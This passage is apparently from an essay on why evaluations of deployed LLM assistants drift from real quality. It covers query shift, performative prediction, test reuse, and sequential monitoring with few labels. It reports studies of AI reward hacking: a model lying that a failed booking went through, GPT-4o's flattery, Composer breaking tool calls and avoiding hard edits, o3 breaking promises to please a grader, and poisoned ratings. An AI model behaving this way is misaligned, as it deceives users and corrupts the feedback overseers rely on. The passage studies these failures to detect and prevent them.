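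Most LLM applications don't retrain in this way. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 14 of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models with no further training. The same process can still occur without retraining if engineers spend their time on what the remaining users ask.

Some evidence from LLM logs suggests that bad responses drive people away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared cases in WildChat and LMSYS where a model refused a prompt with cases where it answered a nearly identical one. This gave 13 reasonably precise estimates, each for one model in one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made the user less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. However, these estimates measure whether a conversation continues, not whether the user returns later, and a refusal can be the right response.

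Users who stay also differ from those who leave. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Bing Copilot users who were active on at least 26 days completed more of their tasks than those active on ten days or fewer, starting with their first conversations. The difference was 7.5 points for research-style questions and 3.6 for simple lookups. This is consistent with poorly served users leaving early. However, two people who checked the completion labels agreed on only 62% of the sample, and many conversations labeled "incomplete" contained no real task, such as one where the user only wrote "Hi".

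*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that people who varied their phrasing more in their first sessions kept using the chatbot for longer. They may have found more uses for it or been more interested from the start. Either way, long-term users are not a random sample of everyone who tried the product.

Some users leave a model and later return to it. *State of AI* (2026) analyses OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. It reports that retention in some groups of DeepSeek users rose again after an initial fall, possibly because people had tried the alternatives and preferred DeepSeek. Customers of a shop with only one assistant can't switch models, but they can phone the shop instead.

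None of these studies follows users from a bad answer to their departure and then to a higher evaluation score. Researchers have measured parts of this process in LLM applications, but only theory and simulation support the full process.

Simulated users are a doubtful replacement for the people who left. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared an LLM simulator with 374 real sales conversations. The simulator reproduced eventual buyers almost exactly, but it was less accurate for people who did not buy. In that group, 13.5% of simulated responses expressed resistance, compared with 25% of real ones, and 40% weighed up the purchase, compared with 22% of real ones. The simulated customers stayed interested when real ones said they were busy or went quiet.

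### The application changes what people ask

Customers can also keep using the assistant but change what they ask it. If it often mishandles product exchanges, they may learn to phone about those and ask it only about delivery dates. Exchange requests then disappear from the assistant's traffic, although customers still want exchanges.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict, which it calls performative. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

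Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θₛ brings about:

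average of ℓ(z; θₛ) over D(θₛ) ≤ average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₛ), for every θ

Retraining a stable model on the data that results from deploying it returns the same model. But stability only means that no other model does better on that data, D(θₛ). Deploying a different model would produce different data, so a stable model can be worse than an available alternative.

Suppose the shop can choose between two versions of its assistant. Version A has a quality of 0.95 on lookups and 0.60 on multi-step tasks. Version B has 0.93 and 0.95. Customers using A have learned to avoid multi-step tasks, which make up only 4% of queries, but these tasks would eventually make up half of queries if the shop used B.

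| | Quality on queries customers send to A | Quality on queries customers would send to B |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.936 | 0.775 |
| Version B | 0.931 | 0.940 |

The team has A and sees only the first column, where A is better, so it keeps A. This choice is stable, but the shop's quality would be higher with B, at 0.940 instead of 0.936. This comparison understates the benefit of B, because A's average leaves out the exchanges that customers now make by phone.

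Updating the evaluation set from live traffic would not reveal the mistake, since the set would match A's traffic perfectly and still favour A. A short A/B test might also miss it, because customers who get B have to discover that it can handle exchanges, and individual habits changed little over six months in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers because the data collected at a stable point give no grounds for changing the model, even if a better one exists.

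How bad a stable point can be depends on the assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, all stable and optimal points lie close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst available model, the one with the highest performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn step by step also converge to stability, so reaching a stable point is weak evidence that a model is good.

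These guarantees don't cover a team that edits prompts by hand, because choosing between prompts is not a smooth, bowl-shaped problem. The usual examples come from lending, traffic prediction and recommender systems, but new features have visibly changed what people ask ChatGPT, so the first half of the mechanism occurs with LLMs too. The second half, in which teams settle on a worse version, is still a theoretical concern.

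One finding about Bing Copilot fits the theory. Between the first and last quarters of their recorded use, people brought it roughly 10% to 30% fewer kinds of tasks and subjects. They may have settled on what worked, or finished experimenting with a new tool. In contrast, less active WildChat users' requests became more varied.

### Tuning on the same test set

A team can also raise its score without improving the application. Suppose an evaluation set has 100 queries, and every version of the prompt passes the same 70, fails the same 10 and has an even chance of passing each of the other 20. All versions are then equally good, with an expected score of 80. If the team tries 20 versions and releases the one with the highest score, its score will be about 84. On new queries of the same kinds, the released version will score about 80.

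This gain comes entirely from luck and shrinks as the evaluation set grows. With 1,000 queries in the same proportions, the best of 20 versions would score about 81.3. Typical evaluation sets are far smaller.

Engineers also read the failed cases and write rules for them. A rule about late parcels may help with all late parcels or only with the one in the test set. The application's prompt can overfit its test cases, just as a judge's prompt can, so it also needs a final test on examples the team has not used to make decisions. If the result is disappointing and the team revises the prompt, the next final test needs new examples.

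There is little evidence from deployed applications of how much scores rise through reuse. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that prompts, the surrounding code and the evaluations become fitted to one model's behaviour. A newer model can then break the agent's workflow, and one team ran old models alongside new ones for this reason. This is a practitioner's report of a related problem, and it does not measure the rise in scores. Microsoft's score was lower on synthetic queries, but its two test sets contained different kinds of query, so the difference cannot be attributed to reuse alone.

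A team could test whether its tuning generalises by drawing two sets at random from the same month's traffic, tuning the application on one and using the other only for scoring. The tuning has generalised if both scores rise equally over the next half-year, but not if only the tuned set's score improves.

### Late labels and old test cases

Some failures take a long time to confirm. A coding agent's output can be compiled and tested right away, but *Measuring Agents in Production* describes an agent that prepares insurance approvals and gets feedback only through later events, such as financial losses or delays for patients. Two of the teams in the paper needed months to collect and label examples. By the time such labels reach an evaluation set, users may be asking for something else.

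Adding recent cases helps only slowly if all the old ones stay. Suppose the shop has 200 cases and adds ten a month, chosen at random from live traffic, and a fifth of that traffic is now about subscriptions. After a year the set has 320 cases, and 24 of them, or 7.5%, are about subscriptions. If quality on subscription questions then falls by 20 points, live quality falls by four points but the evaluation score falls by only 1.5, a difference of about five cases that a team could easily mistake for noise.

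Old cases also push the average up. If a case came from a failure, the team has usually fixed that failure, and the case has passed ever since. The hamel.dev guide suggests running these tests less often or retiring them, starting with the expensive ones that need an LLM judge. The argument for keeping them is that an old bug can return.

It is unclear how often teams follow this advice. In the agent case studies, teams commonly wrote an initial set of questions and answers, collected user interactions and expanded the set with expert review. This procedure adds cases but has no step for removing them.

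Even an up-to-date label doesn't guarantee that a team will fix the problem it reveals. Of the 19 people interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap*, 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. A low score may come from the prompt, the model, the retrieved documents or some combination. One participant's team scored how well answers were grounded in the customer's documents, but nobody would say what they would do if the score was 0.5. Another participant described problems that surfaced late in development, but the team released the product anyway.

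These interviews took place in early 2025, and tools have changed a good deal since. But Naveed and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their review of production monitoring, published in November 2026. Software does much of the detecting and reporting, while people still do much of the investigating and responding.

### When an old evaluation set is good enough

A team can reasonably accept some of this, because some query shift does no harm and better models can reduce the harm from the rest. In the first example, the move from lookups to multi-step tasks lowered overall quality by 10.5 points. If a stronger model raised quality to 0.98 on lookups and 0.93 on multi-step tasks, the same shift would lower it by only 1.5 points.

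Potts and Sudhof provide some evidence that newer models fail less overall. They took 2,000 single-message queries from WildChat and had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer them. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. They add that most of the remaining failures are still invisible, but this finding means little because each test consisted of one query and one answer, so no user had a chance to react.

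The experiment also used queries from 2023 and 2024, so it can't show how well the newer models handle what people ask now. Users may bring harder work to better products. Between April and September 2024, simple lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks on Bing Copilot, while text generation rose from 6% to 12%. Stronger models probably improve faster than users' requests get harder in some products but not in others, and a team can't tell which is true of its own product from old queries alone.

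A fixed set also makes it easier to tell whether the assistant has changed. If the shop swaps half of its cases and the score falls from 0.88 to 0.84, the assistant may have got worse or the new cases may be harder. If the cases and the judge stay the same and the reference answers are up to date, a fall larger than the usual noise means that the assistant changed. Old cases may also cover rare but serious requests, such as reports of stolen cards, that a set closely following live traffic might drop.

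The hamel.dev guide accepts that scores stop being comparable when the set changes, and recommends tracking longer-term progress with product measures such as churn and active users. These measures would work well in the user-loss example, where weekly users fall from 1,000 to 642 while average quality rises. They would not work for the customers who phone about exchanges, because those customers still ask the assistant for delivery dates every week and so count as active users.

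## How feedback is gamed

Most of the errors described so far are accidental, such as the rise in an assistant's average score when customers leave. But when a team uses feedback to train a model or choose between versions, it favours whatever behaviour gets better feedback, even if that behaviour doesn't help users. Raising a measured score without serving its intended purpose is called reward hacking. Ordinary training is enough to produce it, without any bad intent.

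People can also game feedback deliberately, by planting ratings or voting for a model they want to promote. This requires different defences from reward hacking, because a team can block fake accounts, but its own training process creates the pressure toward reward hacking.

### Learning to please simulated users

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a model on feedback. The model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a program, another model or the product's users.

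In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about relying on user feedback. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They updated the model after each round of conversations and ratings, then used the new version in the next round.

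One of the four settings resembles the shop's assistant. A user asked for help with a booking, but the assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant told them the booking had gone through, tried to talk them out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book. In the other settings, it learned to encourage drug use and violence, play down the risks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. These behaviours emerged after only a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

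Realistically, not every user would reward such answers. In the setting where the model acted as a therapist, the researchers therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning they would give good ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It told the two groups apart by background details in the conversation, even when those details didn't describe anyone as gullible.

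A small share of users whose feedback can be gamed offers little protection, because the model can treat them differently and gain from flattering them however other users would react. The small share also makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of conversations go wrong, a reviewer who reads 50 random ones has a 36% chance of seeing no bad ones.

The simulated users are the weak point of the study. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would, only what training can do if a few would. Real Claude users gave higher ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, which suggests that some people do reward harm.

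### Why filters and benchmarks missed it

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the model's results on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A team that relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

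The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, and the filter often did not flag this as harmful. In the therapy setting, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the assistant still learned from borderline conversations that passed.

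The public tests missed most of the harm even without these remedies. Models trained on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. The tests contained few conversations like those in which the model behaved badly, much as the shop's evaluation set contains no questions about subscriptions. A language model that graded the training conversations did better, but it detected open encouragement of drug use more reliably than subtle steering.

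### An update that passed its A/B test

A similar problem occurred in a real product after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI didn't isolate their effect.

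OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions.

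The A/B test was a weaker check than it seems, because thumbs ratings were among its measures as well as part of the training. A comparison of approval rates is fair only if users of both versions are equally ready to press each button, and a flattering version changes how ready they are. In the shop's earlier example, 80% of answers were good and approval was 50%. Suppose a new version flatters customers and only 75% of its answers are good. Charmed customers now give a thumbs-up to 0.8% of the good answers instead of 0.5%, and a thumbs-down to 1.5% of the bad ones instead of 2%. For 100,000 answers:

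thumbs-up: 75,000 × 0.008 = 600

thumbs-down: 25,000 × 0.015 = 375

approval: 600 / (600 + 375) = 62%

The worse version wins by 12 points. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the version itself changes how people rate. A larger test would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice.

The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy is likely when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. This makes sense because someone who asks whether to quit their job has a stake in hearing that their plan is good, while a paid rater reading the same exchange does not.

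OpenAI also says that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and was not a primary focus for the company. Flattery does much more harm when somebody is deciding whether to cut off their family than when they want a spreadsheet formula fixed. The evaluations did not test for flattery, and they probably also contained too few conversations about personal decisions, where it matters most.

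OpenAI watched early use for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight and, for some releases, try new versions with volunteers first. Later in 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The promise to act on testers' impressions may be the most useful of these promises, because a sycophancy evaluation will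 not catch the next problem nobody has thought to measure.

### When a good predictor becomes a target

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much difference user feedback made. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, isolated that effect by comparing three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to users' reactions. It used Love reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to messages from Meta's assistant. These are so rare that the researchers had to raise the share of messages with hearts in their training data to 10%. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart.

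They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But this is a correlation between users. People who enjoy chatting with the assistant may both send more hearts and come back more often, in which case getting them to send more hearts would not make them stay.

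The reward model's offline scores had a correlation of 0.95 with results from live A/B tests. Han and colleagues computed the average predicted score for each of ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared it with the change in hearts in the live tests. They concluded that a team could use the score to block bad releases, as long as the team also checked helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

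But none of those ten versions had been trained directly to raise hearts. Their scores changed as a side effect of other work, and an improvement that made answers friendlier or more useful could raise both the score and the hearts. The correlation is weak evidence of what happens when a model is trained to raise the score itself, because the model can then learn to give answers that score well for reasons that didn't matter before.

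The researchers next trained three versions of a larger model, Llama 3 70B. The reward weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Predicted score | Live hearts | Answers with "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
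| 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained versions learned this pattern and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes replied to unclear messages with one farewell after another. Han and colleagues give "Bye! Sending Love!" as a typical ending.

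The reward model may have remained a fairly good predictor of hearts. Its score rose by 18% and 33%, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The live gains were smaller both times, but hearts are so rare that the margins are wide, from 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and from 19% to 37% for the larger. For the unwanted farewells, the problem was that hearts were a poor measure of satisfaction. Testing the reward model against live hearts again would not have revealed this, because users did send those hearts.

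The farewells explain only a small part of the gain, though. They appeared in about two more answers per hundred in the last version. If those answers got twice the usual number of hearts, they would add about 2% to the total, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some users may have liked the warmer assistant better, which would not be reward hacking. The same training might produce a smaller gain in an application that people use mainly for factual questions.

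The researchers calculated that helpfulness fell by 4% in one version and by 16% in the version that gave more weight to hearts. These percentages mean little in themselves, since the scores come from another reward model and have no natural zero, but they do show that the fall grew with that weight. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. The paper's introduction overstates these results when it says that the training maintained helpfulness and safety.

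### Avoiding the cases that earn bad marks

The coding company Cursor runs a much faster loop, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from live use of its Composer model, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version on its evaluation sets and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several new versions a day.

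In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. People may have complained less partly because they waited less, so the figures don't show how much the code improved.

Because Cursor updates Composer quickly, each update uses reactions to the current version. According to Jackson and colleagues, older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. The quick updates didn't prevent reward hacking, however. Composer has to issue a tool call in the right format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training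 data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

The other case was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

A simplified reward shows why both behaviours pay. Suppose the agent gets +1 for an edit that the user keeps, −1 for one that the user rejects and 0 if it makes no edit. If the chance that the user keeps an edit is p, then:

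expected reward for an edit = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The expected score for an attempt is below zero when the chance of success is less than 0.5, so the agent does better by avoiding those tasks. Counting a broken tool call as −1 removes the incentive to break one. Counting a question as −1 would be a mistake, because some requests really are unclear. A smaller penalty of 0.4 for questions would make the agent attempt any task with a chance of success above 0.3, but some of those tasks need a question, and some tasks below 0.3 are worth attempting.

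An agent can also raise its keep rate, the share of its edits that users keep, which Cursor reports, by avoiding hard tasks. Suppose users make 60 easy requests, for which they keep 90% of edits, and 40 hard ones, for which they keep half. If the agent attempts every request, users keep 74 of its 100 edits. If it instead asks questions on 20 of the hard requests and users then do that work themselves, they keep 64 of its 80 edits. The keep rate rises from 74% to 80%, although users keep ten fewer edits. A team that tracks the keep rate should therefore also track how many requests lead to an edit.

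### Which hacks users would notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but users trying to get work done will object, so each attempt serves as a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but it is uncertain whether the reward does capture what users want.

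The argument holds for failures that users can see and dislike. If an edit stops a program from running, the developer finds out within minutes. The GPT-4o update partly supports the argument, since a few days of ordinary use exposed a problem that the offline evaluations and the A/B test had missed, but by then OpenAI had finished releasing the update.

Cursor's examples support it less well. Its monitoring caught the shift from edits to questions. Each user saw a reasonable question and could not know that Composer was asking more questions than it had the week before. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed people, but the system discarded those examples, so the annoyance did not affect training.

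Users are also unlikely to object to a hack that causes harm later or harms someone else. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, but a security hole, a weakened test or an error message the agent has hidden may go unnoticed for months. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, developers kept more of the less secure code, so a reward for kept edits would not discourage such faults.

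Users also can't rate actions they don't see. In the booking experiment, they gave good ratings because they couldn't see that the tool had failed. Flattery is even harder to catch through feedback, because the people it affects often like it. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result. That should give clearer feedback on whether the result works, but it also means more steps that nobody watches.

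Some of these hacks leave evidence outside the conversation. The shop can check the refunds its assistant announces against its payment records, and a coding company can run a security scanner on accepted edits. These checks are most useful if the team doesn't train on them, or at least keeps some out of training. Flattery leaves no such evidence, so someone has to read the conversations to find it.

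### Siding with the grader

Reward hacking can also affect a team that never trains a model, because the supplier's reinforcement learning may have trained the model to optimize for a grader's approval. This is difficult to detect, since such a model behaves exactly like one that optimizes for helping the user as long as the grader rewards what users want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or its developer by changing what it believed each of them wanted. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then does what it believes the grader wants,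 the model follows the grader over its developer.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete a coding task. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, respectively.

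The same trend appeared with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions more often followed the grader over users, leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents put two of those other authorities in conflict, the results changed much less between versions. This makes it unlikely that later versions were just better at learning from the documents.

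Training that produces reward hacking seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift toward its grader's preference, though the size of the effect varies widely between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by changing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

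These rates don't describe a finished product, because the o3 versions lacked the safety training that a company would normally add before release. The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Still, if a model behaves better when it treats a query as a test, and the stored queries in an evaluation set look like one, its score will overstate how well it behaves with customers, even if the stored queries match the distribution of what customers ask.

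Using realistic test queries and preventing the model from accessing the grader should help reduce gaming. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples. An agent that can read its test criteria may try to satisfy them instead of the request.

### Planted ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a user who can only ask a model questions and rate its answers can change the model for everyone who uses it. They trained small open models on ordinary preference data mixed with deliberately misleading ratings.

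With 200 planted examples out of 2,000, the main model chose an invented fact on up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Its score on a short test of general ability hardly changed, so a routine evaluation would not have revealed the problem. The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%. A few hundred coordinated ratings can therefore affect a model even when honest ratings far outnumber them.

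The effect was usually much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Invented facts appeared in only 16% of such answers even when half of 10,000 examples were planted. An exception was insecure code, which the model produced in 60% of open coding tasks after ordinary amounts of planted feedback. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. They tested models with about 7 billion parameters, and commercial providers may filter ratings in ways that outsiders can't test.

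Ratings can mislead a team even if it never trains on them. Adding 100 false thumbs-down to the shop's 800 monthly ratings would lower approval from 50% to 44%. The shop can limit how much any one account's ratings count, look for sudden clusters of similar ratings, and have a person check a complaint before it becomes a test case. These measures don't help when users reward flattery, because those ratings are sincere.

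### Manipulated votes

Teams often check public leaderboards before choosing a model. The best-known, Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), ranks models by visitors' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated from simulations that about a thousand votes could shift a model's position, because a dishonest voter can often work out which of the anonymous models wrote an answer. The platform already had bot protection and limits on repeated use, and its operators worked with the researchers to add login and other checks. The operators knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking at the time.

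Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In 2025, a special version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to LMArena ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had tuned this version to appeal to voters, and that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Every vote may have been honest, but the ranking was for a model that customers couldn't get.

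A newer defence is to publish how many forged votes a ranking could withstand. If a model wins 5,500 of 10,000 comparisons with a rival, 1,000 forged wins could account for its entire lead. In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) turn this idea into a guarantee that also accounts for chance and for attackers who watch the ranking as it changes. On 1.8 million real votes, one clearly better model's lead over another could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. When they tested all pairs of models at once, they could not certify that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Readers still have to judge whether anyone could have forged more votes than a ranking can withstand.

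Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that a group can manipulate rankings while voting honestly, by asking many questions of a kind that its favoured model handles unusually well. In simulations on about 100,000 votes, this moved some models up by as many as 15 places. Also submitting extra copies of other models raised the maximum to 45. The simulations added at most 10,000 such votes, and the number needed grows roughly in line with the number of votes on the leaderboard. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so it would be much harder to move than LMArena's smaller rankings.

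This is deliberate query shift. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts into groups and weighting each group equally, so that a large number of similar questions can't dominate the result. The approach depends on finding the right groups, since people can choose questions that share a less obvious property than their language. If a team later takes its test queries from the same leaderboard, its evaluation set will also favour models that resemble the one promoted by the people gaming the leaderboard.

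## Detecting a fall in quality from few labels

Users can game ratings or stop giving them, and distance measures show only that queries have changed. Somebody has to grade some of the answers to find out whether they have got worse. Human grades are expensive, so a team wants an alarm that needs only a few. The team also wants to check the numbers every day without raising false alarms every few weeks.

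### Harmful and harmless shifts

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a monitor should ignore changes that don't hurt performance. They trained a small image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Moving a digit sideways did the most harm, though it is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, while drawing a zigzag line over the digit did no consistent harm.

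A team must first decide how much worse the answers may get before it acts. The shop might tolerate an error rate up to five percentage points above the rate it measured at launch. Any shift that keeps the error rate within that limit is harmless for this purpose, however large its Jensen-Shannon distance.

### What daily testing does to false alarms

An ordinary 5% significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once. Suppose the shop grades a fresh sample every day and tests each one. If quality never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* days is:

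1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one false alarm reaches 79% after 30 days, and over a year the team should expect about 18 false alarms. If the team pools all the grades collected so far, each test shares data with the one before, so the chance grows more slowly, but it keeps growing.

| Number of tests | Fresh sample each time | All grades so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
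| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

The team could make each test stricter, for example by running test number *n* at a level of 5% × 6/(π²*n*²), because these levels never add up to more than 5%. But the test on day 30 would then run at 0.0034%, and the shop would miss many real declines. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections give much looser bounds than methods designed for continuous checking, because these corrections don't account for the overlap between one day's data and the next.

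### Sequential monitoring

The method Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starts with a graded sample from before launch, which gives a baseline error rate and an upper confidence bound on it. As graded answers arrive from live traffic, the monitor updates the running error rate, which is the average since monitoring began. It also computes a lower confidence bound on that rate. The bound is valid at all times, meaning that the chance of it *ever* rising above the true running rate stays below a chosen limit, however often the team looks. The monitor raises an alarm when:

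lower bound on the live error rate > upper bound on the baseline error rate + tolerance

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method requires no assumptions about how traffic changes, and it can handle grades that arrive late or in batches.

A bound that is valid at all times needs more grades than an ordinary one. Suppose the shop's baseline error rate is 12%, with an upper bound of 14.5%. Adding a tolerance of five points to that upper bound gives an alarm threshold of 19.5%. In the first example of query shift, the live error rate rose to 22.5%, so its lower bound has to be within three points of the estimate to cross the threshold. An ordinary 95% interval gets that narrow with about 740 grades. A bound that is valid at all times typically needs more than twice as many.

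A long period of stable quality before the fall delays the alarm further. If the error rate is 12% for 200 days and 22.5% from then on, the running average takes another 500 days to reach 19.5%. The team can avoid this delay by starting new monitors regularly and acting on the first alarm from any of them, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If a new monitor starts at every step and each has a false-alarm chance of δ, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ steps. With daily steps, a δ of 5% guarantees an average of at least 20 days, and guaranteeing a year requires a δ of about 0.27%.

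*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a different detector to the same problem and shows that it detects larger increases in error sooner, on average.

An alarm doesn't identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in prompts, the model, retrieval, tools, user feedback and refusal policy as possible sources of drift. Its suggested responses range from human review to suspending one feature. The shop could start narrowing down the cause by rerunning logged queries.

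### Using a model to reduce the number of human labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add grades from a model to this procedure. At each step the monitor receives a random sample of live answers. People grade a few of them, and a model, which can be an LLM judge, grades all of them. The model's grades on the remaining answers give a low-noise but possibly biased estimate of the error rate. Comparing the two sets of grades on the human-graded answers shows how large the bias is:

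estimated error rate = *w* × (model's error rate on the other answers) + (human error rate on the sample) − *w* × (model's error rate on the sample)

The weight *w* determines how much the estimate relies on the model's grades. When *w* is zero, the estimate uses only human grades. If people grade a random sample, the two terms with *w* cancel on average, so even a model that grades badly doesn't bias the estimate.

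For pass rates with a weight of 1, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the equivalent formula:

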